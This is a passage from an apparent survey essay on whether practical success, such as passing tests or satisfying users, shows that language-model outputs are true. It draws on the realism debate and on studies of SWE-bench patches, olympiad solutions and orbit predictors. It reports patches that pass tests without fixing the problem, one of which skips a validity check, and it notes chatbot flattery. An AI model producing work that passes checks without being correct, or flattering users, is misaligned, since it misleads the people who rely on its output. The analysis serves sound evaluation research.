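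Known outcomes can also help in combining models' answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of events and used 160 settled questions to learn how much to weight each model. On 94 later questions, whose outcomes no model could have seen in training, the weighted forecast was more accurate than simple averages or any single model. This is consistent with the forecasting result of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, because their rules used no outcomes and their models' single answers were no better than guesses.

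The historian therefore gains most from a second source that has different evidence about the railway. Four models that learned the date from the same website are like four newspapers that print the same agency report. A single model that searches scanned timetables from the 1960s could reveal the website's mistake, but if it searches the web and finds the same page, it will repeat 1964 and cite that page.

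## The argument from practical success to truth

People also judge an output by what happens when they act on it. If a program runs, a repair holds or a grant comes through, they conclude that the model was right. How strongly a success supports the truth of an output depends on how likely the success would have been if the output were false.

### Four kinds of success

The most direct kind of success is that the claim itself comes true. Suppose a railway society asks a model whether the council will approve its museum by June. The model answers yes, and in June the newspaper reports the approval. If the forecast were wrong, only a mistaken report could make it look right. (The outcome settles the forecast but not the reasoning behind it. The model may have confused this council with another one.)

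Checking what follows from a claim is somewhat less direct. A correct program returns the right result on every valid test, but a wrong program may also pass if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails. Laboratory experiments have the same limitation, because a false hypothesis can predict the same measurement as a true one.

A task is usually a weaker test of a claim when its success also depends on many other things. The historian's grant application, for example, could succeed with the wrong closing year, because the funder asks only whether the station closed before 1970. User satisfaction is the least direct sign that a claim is true, because a reader who cannot check the date may be equally happy with a true or a false one.

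The figures below are invented to illustrate how quickly the evidence weakens. The last column is based on even odds that the claim was true before anyone saw the success.

| Success | Probability if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Claim true, given the success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper reports the forecast approval | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 99% |
| A program passes its tests | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 | 91% |
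| The grant application succeeds | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 53% |
| A reader is satisfied | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 50% |

The ratio for a satisfied reader can even fall below 1, if readers prefer a confident false answer to a hedged true one.

This order has exceptions. A sailor who uses a model's calculation to reach a small island has better evidence for the calculation than an engineer whose program passed one trivial test, because few wrong headings lead to the island.

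### The argument, premise by premise

Philosophers have examined this kind of inference most closely in the debate over scientific realism. Realists hold that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Quantum electrodynamics, for example, predicts the magnetic moment of the electron to better than one part in a billion. Such accuracy would be astonishing if the theory got nothing right about the world.

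Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, put this no-miracles argument in terms of probability. Let $S$ be "the theory is successful" and $T$ "the theory is true":

1. $P(S)$ is high.
2. $P(S \mid T)$ is high: a true theory would probably succeed.
3. $P(S \mid \neg T)$ is low: a false theory would probably not.
4. Therefore $P(T \mid S)$ is high.

With values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.05 for the three premises, the probability that the theory is true comes out at 0.997. But most of that certainty was already in the first premise. Given the other two values, $P(S)$ can be 0.9 only if

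$$0.95\,P(T) + 0.05\,(1 - P(T)) = 0.9$$

which makes $P(T)$ about 0.94 before anyone takes the success into account. It is easy to accept the first premise because it looks like the plain fact that the theory has succeeded. It actually means that success was probable in advance, which is a much stronger assumption.

### Successful theories that were false

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked the links from truth to success and from success to truth. He counted a theory as successful if it explained many things and made correct predictions.

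He argued against the second premise by pointing to theories that were right about what exists but got many details wrong and failed for a long time. The atomic theory of the 18th century did so badly that most chemists abandoned it, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years. Similarly, a long output from a model can fail because of one bad step in a mostly correct plan, so its failure does not show that most of it is false.

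Laudan challenged the third premise by listing successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing. They include the theories of crystalline spheres in ancient astronomy, humours in medicine, phlogiston, and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. His most striking case is the ether that was supposed to carry light. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory predicted an unexpected bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. Experiment confirmed the prediction, but physicists no longer believe the ether exists.

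Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory that referred to real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones that did not. This suggests a pessimistic induction: if most successful past theories were false, today's probably are too. Philosophers still dispute many of the individual cases.

Many realists reply that success confirms only the parts of a theory that produced it. Fresnel's prediction depended on the mathematics of waves, which physicists kept, and not on what the ether was made of. This reply raises the question of whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* presents as central to the debate.

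Laudan thought the reply gives up too much. Realists such as Richard Boyd had held that successful tests support a whole theory, including its deepest claims. If tests support only some parts, a very successful theory can have central claims that are untested and false. The reply also needs a way to identify in advance which parts produced the success. If realists pick the parts that later scientists kept, the reply is true by definition and gives no guidance about current theories.

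The reply is still good practical advice for someone using a language model, because model outputs often mix claims that matter to a task with claims that do not. Suppose a model's output contains a diagnosis, that a faulty driver is making a computer crash, and a recommendation to restart it. The user restarts the computer and the crashes stop. A restart clears many kinds of fault, so the success supports the recommendation much more than the diagnosis. The user can sometimes test whether a claim matters by changing it and repeating the task. If the task succeeds just as often, its success was not evidence for that claim.

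### The base-rate objection

In 2000 Colin Howson raised an objection that applies even if false theories rarely succeed. Magnus and Callender illustrate it with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease, everyone who has it tests positive, and so do 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, and one of them is ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, even though ill people are 20 times as likely as healthy people to test positive.

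A model might propose 1,000 hypotheses to explain a failed experiment. If only one is true and 5% of the false ones pass a check, a hypothesis that passes is still false 98% of the time. Ignoring the share of hypotheses that were true before the check is the base-rate fallacy.

A realist could answer that the argument concerns only the theories that mature sciences accept, nearly all of which are successful. But scientists accepted those theories largely because they were successful. Similarly, if we already know that someone is among the 51 people who tested positive, their positive result gives us no new information, and the chance that they are ill remains 1 in 51.

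Magnus and Callender therefore present realists with a dilemma. If we can find out independently what share of current theories is true, we don't need the no-miracles argument. If we can't, realists have to assume that a good share of them is true, which is what anti-realists deny. The pessimistic induction has the same weakness. Most successful past theories may have been false because most past theories were false, and success could still be a good sign of truth.

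*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. This restriction can matter a great deal if being well established means passing several tests. Three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would multiply the odds by 8,000, raising them in the example from 1:999 to about 8:1, a probability of 89%. But multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the tests, like Lewis's witnesses, are conditionally independent.

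Stathis Psillos defended the no-miracles argument by pointing to cases where ignoring base rates is legitimate. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds that defence inadequate and sees little hope for any purely probabilistic version of the argument. Dyck suggests that realists might do better to present it as an inference to the best explanation. Magnus and Callender had objected that this type of inference persuades only people who already trust it.

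Success is still evidence of truth, even when it falls far short of proof. In the medical example, a positive test raises the chance of illness twentyfold, but only from 0.1% to 2%.

Magnus and Callender also distinguish "wholesale" arguments, about all of mature science, from "retail" arguments about particular things, for which the base rate is often available. Physicists looking for the W particle, for example, could use other well-tested theories to estimate how often unrelated events would look like it. Many questions about model outputs are retail. A firm that wants to know how strongly passing a test indicates that a program is correct can have experts examine 200 of a model's programs and count how many are correct and how many of the wrong ones passed. This method requires cases that can be checked, which the historian doesn't have for village stations whose records have all burned.

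### Trusting a process nobody can inspect

The success discussed so far is that of a single output, but people also trust a new output because earlier outputs from the same system turned out well. Philosophers of science have asked whether past success justifies this kind of trust in computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that people cannot know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified.

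Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, answer with computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt the idea from Alvin Goldman, who compared it to making coffee. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good one tomorrow more likely, but a good espresso made by luck on a bad machine does not.

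Durán and Formanek name four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves the intended equations and that its results match measurements;
- robustness, meaning that different models give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the techniques involved;
- the knowledge of the experts who build and judge the simulation.

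Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other represented populations connected by travel. The simulated epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, although the second infected 5% to 10% more of the population. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to trust the timing. It is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent predictions would be, because the simulations were deliberately given the same starting conditions, and an error in those would have affected both.

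Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and sorts the signs of reliability into three groups: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by scientists and other communities. Durán also stresses that reliability is a propensity to give true results across the relevant range of cases, not merely a good record so far.

The difference matters when a system moves to new cases. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, though according to later reports, many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgment of local doctors. Likewise, a model that has correctly answered thousands of questions about famous railways may do badly on questions about village stations.

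Durán's main example of an excellent record that justifies little is a 2016 neural network. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted criminals and people wanted by the police from everyone else. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real pattern in the photographs.

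Durán thinks this result does not justify calling anyone a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features. Durán also doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. Ptolemy's astronomy is a similar case, since it predicted the positions of planets accurately but was wrong about how they move.

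Computational reliabilism explains when trust in an opaque system is reasonable, but it does not bound the chance of error. Durán and Formanek do not measure how much each ground adds, and Durán acknowledges that the account offers no absolute assurances. Durán also counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand, whether or not it corresponds to the facts. A process that is reliable in this sense could give the historian a wrong year that is still good enough for a grant application.

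### Using an output only as a lead

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that good performance on new data supports confidence in a model's outputs but usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require. He thinks scientists can avoid this problem by using opaque models to find ideas and then justifying those ideas by separate means. Philosophers call these two stages the context of discovery and the context of justification.

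One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection seemed likely. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most and found three that stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and formed a conjecture. After constructing knots that violated it, they revised it into a theorem. For some constant $c$ and every knot $K$ of a type called hyperbolic,

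$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, and vol and inj are the geometric quantities volume and injectivity radius. The theorem's proof does not use the network, so the theorem would be true even if the network's accuracy had been a fluke. The network's success mattered only because it gave the mathematicians a reason to look for a connection and suggested where to look.

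In the other case, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, which geologists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

Duede argues that the improved theory also has its own justification, because it fits basic physics, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory. This justification is weaker than a proof, and part of it is again predictive success, so Laudan's objection applies to the theory even though nobody has to trust the network.

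The historian can use the model's answer to decide where to look first. If the answer is 1964, she can start with the local newspapers from that year. If she finds a report of the last train, that report justifies the date, whether or not the model is reliable. If no such record has survived, she has a lead but no justification for printing the date.

### Success as exposure to correction

A different reason to value practical success is that it gives mistakes a chance to come to light. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, develops this idea for language models. His subject is the model together with everything that can affect its output on a given task, such as records, tools, tests and human reviewers, which he calls an arrangement. An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect and repair new mistakes. This requires five things:

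- information about the relevant facts reaches the arrangement;
- the arrangement can register a mismatch between the output and the facts;
- the check does not simply repeat the error that produced the output;
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a correction;
- the arrangement can make the correction in time, and the correction improves the output.

All five conditions have to be met within one connected process. Suppose an independent monitor correctly reports that a thermometer is drifting, but the staff ignore every alert. The first four conditions hold, but the last one fails, so the readings stay wrong. A coding system can meet all five if it runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault. A system that writes a program once and never runs it can't correct errors this way, even if the program happens to work.

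Corrective control helps explain why some kinds of success are stronger evidence of truth than others. Success is strong evidence when a mistake would probably have caused a visible failure. If a program returns a wrong result, a test can fail and point to the fault, but a wrong closing year in the grant application causes no such failure. User approval can also correct a model, but it corrects how well the model pleases people. Reynolds describes flattery by chatbots as accurate tracking of the wrong target.

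Reynolds agrees that sampling the same model again provides no outside check. A second model's ancestry and overall accuracy aren't enough to show whether it provides one. That requires measuring how often it repeats the first model's errors and how often it rejects correct outputs.

Reynolds takes from pragmatism the idea that practice corrects beliefs, but he does not define truth as what works. His account makes testable predictions. Access to medical guidelines should help a model with questions about what the guidelines recommend, and much less with questions that require measuring something in a particular patient. A measuring tool should help much more with the second kind of question than the first. Reynolds has so far tried the analysis only on simulated data, which he says cannot confirm the account. Corrective control is a capacity to repair errors, so an arrangement that has it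 may still let many errors through.

### From success to a model's beliefs

A more specific form of the argument from success concerns what goes on inside a model. Language models do well at many tasks, and one explanation is that they represent some facts correctly and use these representations to produce their output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for usefully calling such a representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

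*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on questions whose answers we know and expect the model to know. *Coherence* means that it is consistent, does not change when a statement is reworded, and covers combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". *Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

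Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it. For example, if a model recommends taking an umbrella when it rains, they could change its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

Accuracy on a test set is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth only in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because many features other than truth are coherent, a problem that also undermined contrast-consistent search. Models may not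 represent truth in a fully uniform way, since other researchers found that truth seemed to lie in different directions inside a model for positive and negated statements about cities.

A representation can be coherent and used by the model without being accurate. For example, a representation of what most people believe is false wherever most people are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expected this kind of representation to survive consistency checks, and it could also pass the test for use, since altering it would make the model worse at predicting what people write.

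Researchers have found that language models' internal states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a match counts as representing the world only if the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. But Williams points out that the arrangement might match the colours only because it matches patterns in how people write about them, and those patterns might explain the success instead.

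Comparing the representation with known answers, as the accuracy condition requires, narrows this gap but can't close it completely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the test questions must be settled and uncontroversial. On such questions, "true" and "accepted by scientists" give the same answers, so testing can't show which of the two a model represents. They also don't require accuracy on every subject, since a model with real beliefs can have false ones. If researchers found that the historian's model believes the station closed in 1964, that would help explain why it gives the same year in every conversation, but the belief could still be false.

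## Successful outputs that are false

Advice to restart a crashing computer can work even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Researchers have measured how often real outputs succeed despite stating or implying something false.

### Good advice with a wrong explanation

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 two tuning tasks. At each step of a ten-step run, the model read measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, and picked one change from a fixed list. The software then made the change and returned the result.

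In one job, the model tried to speed up short numerical programs by choosing among 12 instructions for the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. It received only rough indicators of the processor's activity, such as the cache miss rate, which is how often the processor fails to find data in its small, fast memory. In the other job, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 possible changes. It received direct measurements, such as the network's loss (a measure of its errors) and the size of its gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the parameters.

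An action counted as a success if performance improved. An explanation counted as grounded if the measurement it named changed as it predicted.

| Job | Action succeeded | Explanation grounded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

If the two percentages cover the same steps, at least 31 of every 72 successful changes to the programs came with an explanation that the measurements did not confirm. Changes with unconfirmed explanations therefore succeeded at least 31/59 of the time, or 53%. Even if every change with a confirmed explanation succeeded, success was at most 1.9 times as likely with a confirmed explanation as with an unconfirmed one (the likelihood ratio). Although a faster program was good evidence that the change had worked, it was weak evidence that the model had correctly explained why.

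One program, jacobi-2d, ran up to 1.3% faster. The model's explanation was that vectorization, which processes several numbers at once, would reduce cache misses. But the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. Measuring the speed-up tested only the claim that the program would run faster, not the false claim about cache misses. Chacón Sartori suspects that the speed-up came from something the indicators did not cover, such as the way the processor fetches data in advance.

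In the training job, a change could fail even when the measurements confirmed the diagnosis behind it. At one step the model said that switching to a basic training method had made training unstable, and the gradients had in fact spiked and the loss was fluctuating more. The model then capped the gradients, and the loss on images held back from training rose from 0.77 to 1.17. This refuted the claim that the cap would help, but not the diagnosis. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 30 of every 40 failed changes followed a diagnosis that the measurements confirmed.

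The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The two gaps differ by 61 points, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 33 to 91. Chacón Sartori also allows for an error of 10 to 15 points in the scores. A measurement can change for an unrelated reason, and a correct explanation can fail if its effect is too small for the indicators to detect. The second problem is probably worse for the compiler job, so 41% may be too low.

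The success rate also seems to depend on the set-up. In a side experiment that varied how many earlier steps the model could see, the average success rate on the compiler job never exceeded 33%, compared with 72% in the main result. In another side experiment, longer reasoning reduced the share of mismatches between action and explanation from 50% to 20% but did not make the programs faster. The two jobs differ in many ways besides the quality of the measurements, so comparing them cannot establish why the gap reversed. The comparison does show that a model can succeed with a wrong explanation or fail with a correct one.

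### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

An accurate forecast is only an indirect test of the picture of the world behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems whose planets moved according to Newton's laws. The model learned to predict each planet's next position from its earlier positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

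Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They trained the network further on a sample of true forces and had it predict others. A search program then looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

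$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

in which the force does not depend on distance at all. As a control, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. From its predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The network was tested on predicting a planet's next position, and its predictions were right. It is less clear whether it had also learned a false law of gravity. It never stated one, and the odd formulas describe its answers to a new question after further training. It may have predicted orbits without using forces, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century when he fitted ellipses to the paths of the planets.

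In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave their networks exact coordinates, where Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of bins, and added noise to the past positions during training. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse, which Kepler used to describe orbits, almost perfectly from the network's internal values. With two, they could instead read the force, which Newton used to explain orbits, almost perfectly.

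The network with the longer view predicted more accurately over long stretches, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating one force at a time. Someone who chose between the two networks by their forecasts would have picked the one that resembles Kepler. Its ellipses are a true description of these orbits, but they would be of little use for a planet that circles two suns. (The comparison has a limit of its own: being able to read a quantity from a network does not prove that the network uses it.)

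Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of large language models on forces. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with ten force values filled in, and asked for the rest without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. These models are well behind current ones, and the task partly required guessing what the numbers meant.

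The board game Othello provides a plainer example of a false output. The researchers trained networks to predict legal moves from a game's record, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Many reconstructed boards had pieces wrong, but their legal moves often matched those on the real board. Someone who used such a board only to find the legal moves would get the right answer even though the board was wrong.

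### Right answers from invalid steps

A solution to a mathematics problem contains at least two claims, that the answer is correct and that the steps establish it. Comparing the answer with an answer key tests only the first. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both for 146 competition problems that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had solved. Graduate students with long experience of such competitions judged the reasoning, and each judgment went through three rounds of review by different people.

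| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Online collection of olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The reasoning was sound for only half of the right answers. Every solution with sound reasoning reached the right answer, but so did 59 of the 88 with unsound reasoning (67%). A right answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 as evidence that the reasoning was sound.

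Guo and colleagues counted a solution as unsound if it contained an unjustified conclusion, even a true one, and one of their categories of error was guessing a general rule from a few examples. Some of the 59 solutions may therefore have left out part of a proof without stating anything false. Those solutions would be false only in implying that their steps amount to a proof.

Other right answers come from coincidence. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asked for the sum of two numbers, $m+n$. Since 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29, a solution with the wrong pair still gave the right total. Asking for $m$ and $n$ separately would have exposed the mistake. In another case from the paper, a model set up an invalid equation, solved it to get −827, and on the next line gave the correct answer, 73.

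Newer models seem to do better, at least in physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. The researchers recorded the first false step in each solution, not whether the answer depended on it, so some of these errors may have done the argument no harm. All 83 solutions with a wrong answer contained a false step too, so the likelihood ratio for a right answer as evidence of error-free steps is

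$$\frac{130/130}{24/107} \approx 4.5$$

This is three times the ratio in the mathematics study, but the two are not directly comparable because Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims as errors, not omitted proofs. Their labels are also uncertain. Physicists and a pair of AI models labelled the solutions separately and agreed in 79% of cases on whether there was an error, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels that matter most here.

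Giving models the right answer did not help them find false steps in solutions that reached it. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for mistakes in the solutions, with and without the confirmed answer. Among solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the share in which the models caught false steps was 30 percentage points higher when they had the confirmed answer. Among solutions that ended in the right answer, it was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance.

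The answer key can be wrong. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that matched one of those answers would have been marked correct for a false answer.

### Code that passes its tests

A program that passes its tests works on the inputs tried, but users usually want it to do what they asked for in general. Researchers can now measure the difference using SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model receives a report of a problem and writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch counts as a solution if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human experts screened for quality.

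Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three automated tools. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed for their own fix. When the researchers ran all of the projects' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to expose differences in behaviour between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. Since a patch can behave differently and still be correct, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From these results, they estimated that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong.

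One of the wrong patches was for a symbolic mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, the library rejected ordinary points with an error that their coordinates were imaginary. The patch made it skip this check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, as the tests required, but the library would now also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

In a larger study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stricter tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

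In one task, the program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches left out the step that converts the password to text but still passed, because "secret" is already text. They failed a test that used a number as the password.

Yu and colleagues built their tests in stages. A language model first wrote additional tests for each task, then more tests for relevant lines of code that the earlier ones never ran. Finally it wrote deliberately faulty patches, and for each one that slipped through, a test to catch it. The table compares these stages with UTBoost, an earlier project that also added tests:

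| Added tests | Tasks where a passing patch now failed | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 0.7 points |
| First additional tests | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
| With tests of code not yet run | 198 of 500 | 11.3 points |
| With tests based on faulty patches | 251 of 500 | 14.6 points |

Making the tests run more of the code did little to help them catch errors, since a faulty line can run without producing a visible error. Trying to get incorrect code past the tests, then revising the tests to reject it, helped more.

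These figures give a rough estimate of how well the original tests detected wrong patches. Thirty systems made about 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks, and 11,041 attempts passed while about 3,959 failed. If the wrong patches were all the failures plus the 2,184 passing patches that the new tests rejected, then 36% of wrong patches had passed the original tests, and a pass would multiply the odds that a patch is correct by about 2.8. The true multiplier would be lower if the new tests also missed some wrong patches.

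For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests could reject correct patches because they required details specific to the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Without those 53 tasks, there are still 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total.

Expert review is stricter still, but it tests whether a patch is fit to merge as well as whether it works. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review AI-written patches as they would any other contribution. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate accounts for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had actually merged.

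Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were rejected only for poor style, which does not make any claim about the program's behaviour false. The models also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would have. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Failing a test doesn't prove that an output is wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests reject correct patches and others accept incomplete ones, so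 results on those tasks are unreliable evidence of whether a patch is correct.

### Severe tests

Those who defend success as evidence can reasonably reply that the tests in all these cases were too weak, since a better test exposed the error each time. A cache counter reading contradicted the explanation for the faster program, a question about forces showed that the orbit predictor had not learned Newton's law in a usable form, and the 25 patches failed when given a numerical password.

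Philosophers of science call a test severe for a claim if the claim would probably fail the test if it were false. In likelihood-ratio terms, the probability of a pass given a false claim must be small. Severity depends on the claim. The test with the password "secret" was severe for the claim that a patch handles that password, since most faults in that part of the code would have made the test fail. It had almost no severity for the claim that a patch handles every kind of password, because a patch without the conversion passed every time.

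The reply is right about where the evidence comes from. Passing a test supports the claims that the test could have shown to be false, and a variety of tests can check more claims. Repeating the same test with the same password adds no evidence.

But severe tests are hard to build when nobody knows the answer. Yu and colleagues needed the developers' correct fix for every task. Vafa and colleagues had to specify a law before they could test for it, and the students who judged the mathematics had official solutions to compare it with. The cache counter is an exception, because anyone could read it without knowing the true cause of the speed-up. A user can often do the same by checking what an explanation predicts beyond the result it was meant to explain.

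It is also hard to tell how severe a test is. UTBoost found inadequate tests for 10 of the 500 tasks, but the later project found wrong patches that had passed the tests for 251. Nobody knows how many a still stricter set of tests would expose. A count of exposed errors, like a count of contradictions, is therefore only a lower bound on the number of errors.

### Could a false claim pass every practical test?

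None of these studies documents a false claim that a model repeats consistently and that passes every test people could feasibly run. Researchers can report an error only after something has exposed it, so the absence of such cases from the literature is weak evidence that they are rare.

Some of the cases come close to being false outputs that are both consistent and successful. The formulas for gravity do not, since they changed from sample to sample. Omitting the password conversion was at least a widespread mistake, and it would never cause trouble on a system where every password is text. Its users could run the code for years and still be wrong to believe that it handles any password. A wrong Othello board can give the correct legal moves for one turn, although a later move may well reveal the misplaced piece.

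False claims are most likely to survive in explanations. Suppose the model's output had attributed the program's speedup to the way the processor fetches data in advance. None of the three indicators available to the model measured this fetching directly, so they might not have contradicted the explanation even if it was false. Two explanations that lead to the same change and predict the same measurements will succeed equally often, whichever is true, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 no matter how many successes there are. The false explanation is as useful as the true one until someone builds an instrument that could distinguish them.

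The same can happen with a plain fact if nothing anyone does depends on it, as with the exact closing year in the historian's grant application. If she printed 1964 and the station closed in 1966, someone would discover the error only by finding a record that contradicts her date, such as a ticket issued at the station in 1965.

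## What happens when models are trained on agreement or success

Developers also train models on agreement and success, rewarding a model when its answers match one another or pass a test. Training makes such answers more common, which can make the model more accurate. But it also makes false answers more likely to match or pass, so matching or passing becomes weaker evidence that an answer is true.

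Take again the model whose most frequent answer is true for 300 of 400 questions about local history. Its samples were unanimous for 270 of the true answers and 30 of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose its developer trains it to agree with itself, and afterwards it is unanimous on 297 of the true answers and 90 of the false ones. The ratio is now

$$\frac{297/300}{90/100} = 1.1$$

A unanimous answer is true 77% of the time instead of 90%, hardly better than the 75% for all answers.

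The training might also correct some answers. If the most frequent answer became true for 360 questions, and the rates of unanimity stayed the same, a unanimous answer would be true 91% of the time, as often as before the training. But 90% of all answers would now be true, so unanimity would add almost no evidence that an answer is true.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In mathematics the score usually comes from comparing the output with a known answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the known answer with the model's own majority vote, which let them train on the test questions themselves without using the answers. (The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning.) For each question the model writes 64 replies, and a program finds the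 most frequent answer $\hat a$. Reply number $i$, with the answer $a_i$, then earns the reward

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{a_i = \hat a\}$$

which is 1 if the reply matches the result of the vote and 0 if it does not.

As the model changes, so do its votes, and with them the labels. The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training, in percent:

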